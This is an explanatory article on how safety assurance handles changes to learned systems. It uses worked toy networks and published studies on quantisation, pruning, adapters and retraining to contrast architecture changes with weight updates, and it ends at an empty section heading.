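# Architecture changes and weight updates in the safety assurance of learned systems

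## Architecture, weights and what safety assurance asks of a change

A learned system is a computer system in which at least one component learned its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such components to flag tumours on scans, carmakers use them to detect pedestrians, and the language models behind chatbots consist almost entirely of them. After release, engineers sometimes change only a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, and sometimes change its architecture, or structure. Safety assurance is the work of establishing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people who do this work must decide how each change affects the existing evidence. People disagree about whether architecture changes and weight updates should be treated differently.

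### How a neural network computes its output

Most of the models in question are neural networks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its glossary of digital health terms, describes a neural network as interconnected nodes arranged in an input layer that receives data, one or more hidden layers that process it, and an output layer that presents the result. Each node, or unit, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The bias counts as a weight here because the network learns it in the same way. One common function keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero.

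A toy network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit is enough to show the parts. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂ and suppose the network sounds an alarm when its output is above zero. After training, its units might compute:

- hidden unit A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- hidden unit B = max(0, 0.5x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = 2A + B − 2.5

For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both hidden units come to 1, the output is 0.5, and the alarm sounds. The architecture is the number of units, which units feed which, and the rule about negative totals. The weights are the nine numbers in the three formulas, including the 1, −1 and 0 that are implicit in A's formula. The network needs both to compute an output, because the architecture determines where each weight is used.

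Lowering the weight on A from 2 to 1.4 is a small weight update. The output for the same inputs falls to −0.1, and the alarm stays silent. Adding a third hidden unit is an architecture change that introduces four new numbers: two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. If the engineer sets the outgoing weight to zero, the network gives the same output as before for every input, so the change is function-preserving. With any other value, some outputs will probably change.

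Real architectures differ in kind as well as in size. A convolutional network, the usual example for images, slides a small window over the picture and applies the same weights at each position, so it can find an edge anywhere in the picture. Developers choose an architecture for many reasons. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by medical device regulators from several countries, mentions accuracy on scans and also hardware, since a device with little memory may need a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one.

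Training finds the weights. The developer picks a loss function, a formula that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and a program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Health Canada (2023) calls this program the training algorithm, the procedure that establishes a model's parameters by analysing data. Suppose the right output for the case above is 1 and the loss is the squared error. The output of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight on A is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −1, so raising that weight lowers the loss. The program subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, from the weight, which raises it from 2 to 2.1. The output rises to 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.16. In practice the program adjusts all the weights together and repeats the step many times over the training data.

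The "tenth" in that step is a training setting, or hyperparameter, which the developer chooses, like the number of passes through the data. Practitioners often call the number of layers a hyperparameter too, but it is clearer to treat it as architecture because, unlike the step size, it remains part of the finished model. Training data and step sizes affect the finished model only through its weights. "New weights, same architecture" in a release note may therefore mean a new data set, a new training setting, or both.

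The FDA separates three sets of data by use. Developers fit the weights on training data, compare a few candidate models (with different architectures or hyperparameters) on tuning data, and measure the chosen model on test data not used in training. Many machine learning engineers call the tuning step "validation". The FDA avoids the word there because it has a regulatory meaning, and safety engineers use it in a third sense.

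### What safety assurance asks for

Safety engineers start from hazards, the ways a system could lead to harm. For the toy alarm, one hazard is silence while a patient gets worse. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the bodies that advise the US government on science, gives the usual order of work. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, devise measures against them, write those measures as safety requirements, and design the system to meet them. They then verify that the system meets its specification and validate that it is fit for its purpose. A network can pass verification by reaching the required accuracy on its test recordings and still fail validation because the recordings came from healthier patients than the ones on the ward. Maintenance and monitoring follow, along with formal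 certification in some sectors.

A learned component fits this order badly because nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The data have to serve as the specification instead, and as the National Academies note, data never cover every combination of inputs, so odd behaviour can go unnoticed. Their study mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background. Testing its accuracy on photographs like those in the training set would not have exposed this.

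Engineers gather the results of all this into a safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, a 2026 paper on cars steered by a vision-language model, defines an assurance case as a structured, auditable collection of arguments backed by evidence, and treats a safety case as an assurance case that concerns safety. Such a case depends on specific evidence. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) give the example of an object classifier whose risk depends on how often it meets a certain object and how often it misclassifies that object. Testing shows an accuracy of 0.87, and the engineers assume one encounter in ten hours of operation. The classifier would then make an error about once in 77 hours, a rate the engineers argue in the safety case is tolerable.

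If engineers retrain the classifier, the 0.87 describes a model no longer in use, and the new figure may be higher or lower. Picardi and colleagues at the University of York point out that one may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, similarly concludes that engineers cannot presume that evidence from one configuration of a whole machine still holds after a material change. The list of hazards still applies after retraining, and the assumption of one encounter in ten hours may too. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) includes task definitions and scoring procedures among the things evaluators can often reuse, but says that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the model has materially changed.

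Assurance engineers expect at least regression testing, which means running the tests on the new version and comparing the results with the old version's. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) asks for evidence that a retrained or modified algorithm performs at the same level as its predecessor. Two versions with equal average performance can still have negative flips, which are inputs that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

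### Locked, retrained and continuously learning models

The FDA defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A language model that picks its words partly at random fails the first condition even if all its weights are frozen, and IMDRF accepts that some models' outputs will vary from those in premarket testing without being better or worse. For updates, the second condition is what matters, because it means the weights stay the same until somebody replaces them.

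Developers usually do update a locked model. In periodic retraining, they collect newer data, train the model again away from the field, test it and release a new version, which is also locked. ISO, the international standards body, says in its guidance on medical devices that a model can need retraining after a period of use to redefine its parameters. According to Picardi and colleagues, engineers can retrain on a fixed schedule if the environment stays stable for known periods, or otherwise monitor the incoming data and retrain when its distribution shifts. Either way, they mix old data with the new, because a network trained only on new cases tends to lose what it learned from the old ones.

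A continuously learning model changes while in use, through a process its maker defined beforehand. FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* divides this process into learning, for instance when new cases enter the training database, and updating, when the new version goes into use. After an update, the same scan could get a different answer. FDA also noted that the medical products it had authorised up to then were typically locked rather than continuously learning.

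Some arrangements fall between these. IMDRF describes devices that the manufacturer retrains on local data at each hospital, so one product with one architecture may run with different weights at every site. Fine-tuning also changes only weights, but often for a different purpose than retraining. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes the two by goal, saying that retraining restores performance on the original task while fine-tuning adapts the model to a new one. On that view, fine-tuning calls for a fresh review of the intended use and retraining strictly for the original task does not, even though the mechanism is the same.

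### Three positions on how to treat a change

One position is to classify a change by what the engineers altered, so that a new architecture triggers more scrutiny than new weights in the old one. The best short argument for this is practical. Engineers can classify the change from the design before running any tests, and a new architecture usually brings new weights too, so it disturbs more at once. There is little support for this position in the work discussed so far. The closest is the FDA's discussion paper, which lists a "major change to the SaMD algorithm" (SaMD is software as a medical device) among the reasons for a new submission.

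The same paper leans more heavily towards classifying a change by its effect on behaviour. It groups retraining on new data with a change of architecture, as modifications related to performance, and separates them from changes to the inputs or to the intended use. The reason is that harm comes from what a system does, and a missed tumour harms the patient whether or not the network's architecture has changed. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, likewise argue that certification should address how the application behaves, but they also examine how the model was made. In their worked example, a malware detector failed to catch any of the disguised malware they sent it. The likely reason, found by inspecting the training process, was that the developers had used neither of two standard techniques for hardening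 a model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also puts fine-tuning, replacement and online adaptation of a model in a single entry on its list of relevant changes, and scales the retesting to matters such as core behaviour and exposure to hazards. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would move the focus of assurance from the model to the system around it, with explicit contracts for what a learned component may assume and what its outputs should satisfy.

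The strictest position treats every changed model as a new one. If the size of a change doesn't show how much behaviour will change, only a full assessment covers the risk. Picardi and colleagues report that current practice would require a full assessment and a new safety case after retraining, but they want effort to be proportionate to the change. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives a more formal version of the strict position for language models that analyse study data and reach decisions. It treats every update as producing a new version, whatever the update was and whoever made it. The paper allows an exception where software confines the model to fixed sequences of steps and the validation covered any choice among them. The model can then be replaced without new validation, because the bound on errors never depended on how the model chose.

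### What a wrong rule costs

A rule that is too strict keeps systems with known faults in use. IMDRF warns that a model's outputs can become steadily less accurate even when the model stays the same, because patients, equipment or clinical habits change around it. The National Academies give the example of a car that encounters a new kind of vehicle. Its makers have to collect examples, retrain the perception system and adjust the planning. Until the update is approved, cars already on the road keep driving with the fault. Requiring a full reassessment after every retraining also gives developers a reason to group fixes together and release them rarely.

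Deciding when to retrain a model is hard even without an approval step. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of poor performance, and note that the ratio between the two can be hard to determine. Developers often have only a few recent examples on which to base the decision. A demanding approval rule raises the cost of retraining, which makes it rational to keep a worse model for longer.

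A rule that is too lax lets untested behaviour into use. *Zeno* (2023), which presents a tool for checking how models behave, reports interviews with 18 practitioners, all of whom updated their models as they designed better architectures, gathered more data or came across failures. An update can improve overall performance and still introduce new failures. One team's product needed filler words such as "um" in its transcripts, but the Google speech-to-text service it used stopped detecting them after a model update. The change may well have been an improvement for most customers. The team, which had no control over when the service changed, moved to Amazon's.

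## Establishing exactly what has changed

Assuring a change starts with comparing the old and new versions and recording every difference that could affect the output. This change record has to cover more than layers and weights, because the model that runs in the product often differs slightly from the one that training produced. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), guidance for European space projects, distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which engineers make by adapting the trained model to its target platform. That step can involve a converter, a lower-precision number format and a different processor, so two products that start from the same trained model can give different answers.

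### The change record

| Entry | What the engineer compares |
|---|---|
| Structure | Layers, units, connections and operations in the exported model |
| Weights | A hash of each weight file, then the size and place of any differences |
| Training data | Versions, labels, exclusions, and the split into training, tuning and test data |
| Training settings | Starting weights, step size, number of passes, random seed |
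| Numerical precision | Number format, and the data used to calibrate any rounding |
| Compiler or converter | Name, version and options, including the defaults |
| Hardware and serving software | Processor, runtime library, how many inputs run at once |
| Code around the model | Input scaling and decision thresholds |

Comparing file hashes is an easy way to confirm that weights are identical. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice two files with the same hash have the same contents. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, used a copy of a Llama model from a public mirror and reported that its hashes matched those of the official release. A mismatch shows only that the files differ, which could be due to a billion new weights or one edited line of description.

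Differences in precision, converter and hardware are easier to miss. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) put four image classifiers and a sentence-sentiment model through four widely used converters, keeping the weights fixed, and compared every decision with the original model's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. The 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed no decisions. But one converter's default setting allows a faster format with fewer digits, and this changed nine decisions made by MobileNetV3, a small classifier. Recording that conversion as "32-bit, unchanged" would therefore have been wrong.

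Converting a model to 8-bit numbers adds another source of variation. The converter chooses its rounding ranges by running a few hundred sample inputs. Rane converted ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, twice, using a different set of 256 samples each time, and the two 8-bit builds disagreed on 3.44% of images. Rane also cites a test by Shin in which one 8-bit model ran on seven classes of hardware, and its decisions matched only between machines that used the same low-level integer routines. Server load can also change a model's output. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) cites a measurement in which going from one client to 64 at once changed up to 3.2% of a language model's answers, even though the model itself had not changed.

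### One network, three changes

Suppose a network has one input x and one hidden unit, h = max(0, 2x − 1). Its output is y = 3h, and an alarm sounds when y exceeds 2. The network has three parameters (2, −1 and 3), and the alarm sounds for any x above 5/6, or about 0.83.

An engineer duplicates the hidden unit and gives each copy an outgoing weight of 1.5. This changes the structure and raises the number of parameters from 3 to 6, but y stays the same for every x because 1.5h + 1.5h = 3h.

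If the structure stays the same but the weight 2 changes to 0.4, the hidden unit at x = 1 computes max(0, 0.4 − 1), which is zero. The output falls from 3 to 0, and the alarm does not sound until x passes about 4.17. Engineers can work out in advance how far this weight can safely move, but calling the change a "weight update" does not specify that limit.

Counting the changed weights doesn't help either. If all three parameters are replaced so that h = max(0, 4x − 2) and y = 1.5h, the hidden unit always gives exactly twice its old value. The outgoing weight is half as large, so y is again unchanged for every x, yet a comparison of the weight files would show that all three parameters had changed. Algebra is enough to show that the outputs match in a network this small, but for a large one engineers usually have to run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

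### Function-preserving changes

*Net2Net* (2015) introduced unit duplication as a way to start training a larger network from a smaller one that already works. To widen a layer, the engineer copies some of its units and divides each copied unit's outgoing weights by the number of copies. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) writes out this rule for whole layers. To deepen a network, the engineer inserts a layer that at first passes its input through unchanged. This works with the function max(0, z), because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. It fails with some other functions, such as the logistic function, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, so applying it again in the new layer changes the result.

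Other function-preserving changes make a model smaller or faster. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean, divide by a spread, and then rescale and shift the result. The four numbers involved are usually fixed after training, so an engineer can fold them into the layer before. If that layer computes 2x − 1, and normalisation subtracts 1, divides by 2 and multiplies by 4, the combined result is 4x − 4, so one layer with weight 4 and bias −4 can replace both. The fold is valid only if the mean and spread are fixed. Some systems recalculate them from incoming data, and folding would change how those systems behave.

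An engineer can merge parallel branches in a similar way. If one branch computes 0.5x, another computes 1.5x and the network adds the results, a single branch computing 2x gives the same output. The engineer can't generally merge the branches when each applies max(0, z) before the addition.

The algebra is exact, but computers round, so doing the same sum in a different order can change the last digits. In Rane's strict 32-bit conversions, the raw scores moved by at most 0.0045, which changed no decision on the inputs tried. Mistakes are probably a bigger worry than rounding. If the engineer duplicates the hidden unit in the alarm and forgets to halve the outgoing weights, y becomes 6h and the alarm sounds from x = 0.67 instead of 0.83. An assessor should therefore ask for both the algebra and a comparison of outputs from the released files.

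The guarantee also lapses once the network is trained again. The original alarm network and its duplicated version both give 3 at x = 1. If each is trained for one step towards a target of 2, with squared error and a step size of 0.01, the original's output falls to about 2.62 and the duplicated network's to about 2.78. The outputs now differ because the two networks computed the same function with different parameters, and training adjusts the parameters.

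### Single weights that can ruin a language model

The change from 2 to 0.4 was drastic partly because the network had only three parameters, but changing one weight can also badly damage a model with billions. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting a single weight to zero could increase a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. According to Apple, whose researchers did the work, removing thousands of other unusually large weights from Llama-7B, some larger than the critical one, did only slight damage. The critical weight is in an early layer and produces one enormous value, which the network carries through all its later layers. This value lowers the probability of common function words. Without it, the model gives those words too much probability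 and content words too little.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed between one and six of the published super weights in each of five models, and all five collapsed. For OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13 to almost 48,000. They then zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, saw no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they picked those weights by size, while the published ones were found by tracing abnormal values through the network. Llama-3.2-3B was one of the five unaffected models, but Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, ranked the weights of a Llama-3.2-3B model by multiplying each one by the slope of the loss. When they zeroed about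 1,500 of them, or one in two million, the model's scores fell close to zero on most of the tests.

Fragility varies between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single channel reduced LLaDA-8B to repeating itself, while removing the corresponding channel from Llama-3.1-8B slightly lowered its accuracy. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) zeroed the suspect weights in several mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of their many subnetworks. Only one, from the Qwen3 family, lost coherence. It produced gibberish in conversation but still scored above chance on a multiple-choice test, so that test alone might not have revealed the damage.

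Training a small number of weights can cause a collapse similar to that from deleting a model's most important ones, although ordinary retraining may never do anything comparable. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 positions that they had ranked as super weights, OLMo-1B's accuracy on school science questions fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random positions in the same type of layer raised it to 64%, though they ran that comparison only once. If updates were classed as minor whenever they changed few weights, both of these would be minor.

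### Changes on the border

An adapter is a small trainable part added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. LoRA, a common kind, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product, multiplied by a fixed scaling factor, to a weight matrix W. In the OLMo-1B model that Subramanian and colleagues adapted, W is 2,048 by 2,048. B and A together hold 32,768 numbers, but their product has a value for each of the 4.2 million positions in W. Across the whole model, the researchers trained 0.16% as many parameters as the model contains and changed every position in the matrices they adapted.

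While the adapter is separate, the model has extra operations, which makes this an architecture change. If the engineer instead adds BA to W and discards the adapter, the model has its old structure with new weights, and its outputs are the same as with the separate adapter, apart from rounding. In the alarm network, adding a second path from x to the hidden unit with a weight of −1.6 makes the unit compute max(0, 2x − 1.6x − 1), which is the faulty max(0, 0.4x − 1) from before. A developer could ship that fault as an architecture change by keeping the two paths separate, or as a weight update by merging them first. If the approval rules treated the two differently, the developer could choose the easier route.

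Pruning can also be either a weight update or an architecture change. Engineers can set individual weights to zero, which leaves the structure intact, or remove whole units, which changes it. Zeroing everything a unit sends onward has the same effect on the output as deleting the unit. Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, silenced units in this way in a model that predicts collisions from dashcam video. With half the units in one type of layer silenced, the model still ranked clips fairly well. The chance that it scored a collision clip above a harmless one fell from 0.79 to 0.75. But at the old alarm threshold of 0.5, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of collisions caught and the share of harmless clips left alone) fell from 0.71 to 0.58, because pruning had narrowed the range of scores and the threshold was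 no longer in the right place. A new threshold chosen on separate data raised balanced accuracy to 0.68. The change record therefore needs an entry for the code around the model, including any thresholds applied to its scores.

Average accuracy can also hide losses concentrated in particular classes or inputs. Earlier work by Hooker and others, summarised in *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), found that pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy but lost most on a few classes and on rare or difficult images. *Input-Layer Starvation* adds that in small network-intrusion detectors, most of the damage came from the pruning recipe and was avoidable. Fine-tuning alone can also affect classes unevenly. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), it shifted an image model's accuracy on individual classes by about 5.3 percentage points, and removing 70% of the weights as well shifted it by another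 5.7. Much of both figures is noise, because there were only 50 test images per class.

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, which rounds them. Suppose rounding turns the weight 2 in the alarm network into 1.95. At x = 1 the output is 2.85 and the alarm still sounds. At x = 0.84 the output drops from 2.04 to 1.91 and the alarm stays silent. Only inputs near the threshold get a different result. Rane found this pattern in the 8-bit models that kept their accuracy. In a typical case, the original ResNet-50 labelled a picture a golden retriever, with a probability of 0.14 against 0.12 for a cocker spaniel, and the converted model labelled it a cocker spaniel.

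Many individual decisions can change while average accuracy barely moves. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy but differed from the original on 4.07% of decisions, about 320 images. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones (negative flips). The remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found that corrections and new errors were even more closely balanced in a reward model, which scores other models' answers. Rounding its weights to 4 bits moved its accuracy from 88.41% to 88.38% but changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

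A compressed model described as near-lossless can still give different outputs from the original. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its compressed Qwen3-8B agreed with the original on more than 96% of tokens, the word fragments that a language model picks one at a time, so it would have chosen differently on up to one token in 25. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed a model that answers questions about pictures, and 265 of its 9,000 answers changed. They also found that the model's underlying yes-or-no scores could shift before any answer changed, towards the scores it gave when they replaced the picture with an average one.

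A changed decision may be harmless. When Shewale and colleagues used compressed reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, the pick changed for 15% to 66% of problems, depending on the model and method, but the final answer changed for only 3% to 10%. Some 8-bit conversions are less benign. Rane put one EfficientNet classifier through the recipes of different converters, and the share of changed decisions ranged from 17% to 98%. Rane suggests a check that takes little effort, which is to pick the 200 inputs on which the original model is least certain before converting it, then see whether any answer changes afterwards. This check caught every converted model that had changed at least 0.5% of its decisions on the full test set.

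Distillation and retraining from scratch are easier to classify as architecture changes or weight updates, but they show that this distinction can be a poor guide to how much the new model has in common with the old one. In distillation, the student network that imitates the old one may have a different structure and need not share any of its weights, so engineers have to measure any resemblance between them. Retraining from scratch keeps the structure and replaces every weight, starting from random numbers. By the usual definition it is a weight update, as is a fine-tuning run that slightly changes a few values, yet the retrained model has less in common with the old one than the duplicated alarm network has with the original. ECSS lists pruning, quantisation, distillation, fused layers and compilers together as optimisation methods, without separating architecture changes from weight updates.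 It says that the resulting model can go through all the evaluations and tests again, and recommends repeating them on the target hardware.

### What an assessor can infer from the label

The term "architecture change" is informative because it means the amount or order of computation may be different, which makes earlier measurements of speed and memory suspect. In another of Zhou's experiments, merging near-identical pieces of neighbouring video frames partway through the network cut processing time from 12.7 to 7.2 milliseconds per clip, with little sign of worse predictions. A weight update on the same software and hardware will usually not change timing. An architecture change can also break anything that refers to a particular layer or unit, such as a monitor that reads a value inside the network.

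The label given to a change is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. Felicio compared 802 altered copies of 19 language models with their originals. The copies had rounded or pruned weights, random noise added to the weights, or entire layers removed. For each copy, Felicio measured the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for the next token. If the old model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the new one gives 0.5 and 0.5, the total variation is 0.1. Across very different alterations, the share of positions at which the most likely token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. With a related measure of distance, the copies that had lost layers changed only about 5% fewer top choices than the common trend predicted.

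Once someone has measured how far the outputs moved, knowing that the structure changed adds little information about how many decisions differ. The structural change may still affect which decisions differ, and Felicio warns that equal numbers of changed decisions need not be equally serious. Whether the structure changed is known before any tests, so it is useful for planning the work, but it is a bad reason to skip any of it.

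The change record therefore needs to include whether and how the output changed, alongside the label. The duplicated alarm network would be recorded as "structure changed" and "output equal for every x, shown by algebra". The version with the weight 0.4 would be recorded as "structure unchanged" and "alarm now silent for readings between 0.83 and 4.17".

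## Working out which safety evidence still holds

Once engineers know what has changed, they decide which evidence in the safety case still applies to the new version. Safety engineers call this change impact analysis, and they were doing it long before machine learning. According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), developers traditionally do it by hand, deciding whether the evidence still supports its claims, checking that the argument reflects any new or updated safety requirements, and reviewing the argument's logic. The work is harder with a learned component because much of the evidence consists of measurements of one set of weights.

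### A stop sign detector, step by step

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a worked example for the British standards body BSI. It considers a self-driving car that finds stop signs with a camera and a neural network. It starts with the number of stop signs the car is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles and derives requirements for the network from that limit. One requirement is that the network must detect a stop sign, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

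*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same example to present AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a learned component's safety case. The paper combines the requirements into one score, mean average precision, which falls when the network misses signs, reports false ones or puts them in the wrong place. The score must be at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions.

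Suppose the network does badly in fog, and the developers retrain it with the same architecture and several thousand extra photographs taken in fog. The impact analysis might go like this:

1. Link every item of evidence to the version it describes. A test report should name a weight file, a data set and a machine. Without these links, the engineer has to assume that the change affects everything.
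2. Check the hazards and requirements. The car can still run a stop sign, and its brakes and top speed are the same, so the 95% requirement stands.
3. Check the data. AMLAS has separate claims that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Earlier checks of the labels on the old photographs still count. But the example requires equal numbers of each road sign, so if all the new photographs show stop signs, the balance claim fails.
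4. Check the claims about learning. AMLAS has one claim for the type of model, one for its parameters and one for the development process. The developers chose YOLO, a widely used object detector, because it had worked in similar systems, and that reason survives retraining. The claim about the parameters has to be argued again.
5. Check the test results. They all describe the old weights, so the engineer marks them void and follows the links upwards. Without fog results, nothing supports the claim that the network meets its requirement in fog, and the claim that the car stops at stop signs loses part of its support too.
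6. Check the installed version. The car's computer runs a converted copy with rounded weights, which is why Paterson and colleagues would rerun the verification tests on the target hardware. The new weights will round differently from the old ones.

The engineer can usually reuse the old verification photographs. AMLAS keeps verification data away from the developers so that they can't fit the network to the test. But if the developers chose the new fog photographs by studying which verification photographs the old network got wrong, they have broken that separation, and the engineer needs new verification photographs.

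*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, with the last category for claims that are hard to judge. Each reopened claim has an estimate, made at design time, of the cost of producing its evidence again. Engineers prioritise these claims by this cost and by their importance for safety, and note whether each one needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

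Software can do part of the tracing. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) attaches tags to the argument and turns each piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula, so that a query can find the evidence that a change has invalidated. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) covers arguments about data. When the range of inputs to a pedestrian detector changes, its tool traces the effect on data sets and performance requirements and recommends what to do.

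Picardi and colleagues want people who understand the safety case to judge the impact of a change and to record how they reached their judgement in a change impact report. They don't expect anyone to automate this assessment. The assessors may also decide to leave the model unchanged and restrict its use, for instance by keeping the car off the road in thick fog.

Impact can also spread through training. Some robots learn to act using a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that a controller trained on such predictions can keep the biases it learned from them, even if it no longer consults the world model during operation. Correcting the world model would then leave the fault in the controller until engineers retrained the controller too. If they had also used the faulty world model to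 test controllers, they would have to re-examine those test results.

### What each change does to the evidence

If the developers replace the stop sign network with a larger one, the engineer has to repeat most of this analysis and also check how fast the new network runs. At 20 metres per second, the car covers the last 80 metres before a sign in four seconds. A network that takes 40 milliseconds per frame processes 100 frames in that time, and one that takes 50 milliseconds processes 80. Hawkins describes a system architect using the frame rate to decide how many detections per sign the car needs. A slower network could therefore meet the 95% requirement while invalidating the reasoning behind it.

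For a change that alters at least some outputs, the effects are roughly these:

| Evidence | After a weight update | After an architecture change | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Usually holds | Usually holds | Hazards depend mostly on how people use the system, but a new kind of error can add one |
| Requirements | Hold | Usually hold | A slower model can upset assumptions about time |
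| Data adequacy | Void where the data changed | Void where the data changed; sufficiency needs a check | A larger model may need more data |
| Rationale for the model type | Holds | Void | It justifies the old structure |
| Behavioural tests | Void | Void | They measured the old outputs |
| Robustness results | Void | Void | Sensitivity to fog or noise depends on weights and structure together |
| Timing and memory on the target hardware | Usually hold | Void | Structure largely sets the amount of computation |
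| Runtime monitors | Void until rechecked | Void, and may need a redesign | Their settings fit the old model, and a new structure may lack the values they read |
| Confidence calibration | Void | Void | The relation between confidence and accuracy can shift |
| Explanations | Void | Void, and the method may not apply | They describe how the old model reached its outputs |
| Service history | Void as a failure rate | Void as a failure rate | The old version produced it |

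The entry for hazard analysis includes "usually" because experience can reveal hazards that the designers missed. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support tool for prostate cancer whose hazard analysis had to be revisited during deployment. One newly identified hazard was that the tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue. A score that counted only correct detections would not have reflected this error. Retraining or redesigning a model could introduce a similar error, so the engineer should at least reread the hazard analysis after either change.

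Service history is partly reusable. Ten thousand hours of driving with the old detector help to show how often cars encounter stop signs, but they don't establish the new detector's failure rate. If the old detector counted the signs, the count leaves out those it missed.

Some explanations highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Engineers have to produce explanations again after an architecture change or a weight update, and some methods work only with certain architectures. Some language models write out intermediate reasoning in words that a person or program can check. A new architecture that passes numbers between steps instead would remove this evidence.

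Separate evidence about the data is useful because it can remain valid when everything else changes. Anisetti and colleagues certify the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. The training data for their malware detector passed a check for planted samples and could receive a certificate. That certificate could remain valid if the developer retrained the detector on the same data with better hardening. The scheme covers architecture and parameters with a single certificate, so changing either would require reassessing it.

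### Why an architecture change usually voids more

The main argument for treating the two kinds of change differently is that an architecture change usually voids all the evidence a weight update voids, and more. In the table, both changes void the behavioural tests, robustness results, calibration, explanations and failure rates. An architecture change also voids the rationale for the model type and the measurements of time and memory, and it may remove the signals a monitor reads.

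Timing is the clearest case, because an ordinary network does the same multiplications for every input, whatever its weights. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, and one with 1,500 of each needs 2.25 million. The worst-case run time, the longest the computation can take on the target processor, therefore depends mostly on the network's structure and the hardware. New operations can slow a network down more than extra copies of old ones, because the processor may have no fast routine for them. A larger network may also no longer fit in the fastest memory. Measuring the average speed can miss these problems if the slowdown appears only when the processor is busy with other work.

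Timing evidence gathered before a weight update still holds only if the weights can't change how much computation runs, but in some systems they can. In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights decide which subnetworks process each input, so new weights can send too much work to one processor. A language model's weights affect how long its answers are. After retraining, an object detector may propose more candidate boxes, which gives the program that removes duplicates more to do.

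Function-preserving changes are a bigger problem for the argument. Duplicating the hidden unit in the earlier alarm network means timing must be measured again, but the behavioural results still hold, apart from any effects of rounding. Changing the weight from 2 to 0.4 invalidates the behavioural results but not the timing measurements, so neither change invalidates everything the other does. A rule that dropped the "usually" from the argument would therefore require needless behavioural tests after some structural changes.

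### Monitors and confidence after a weight update

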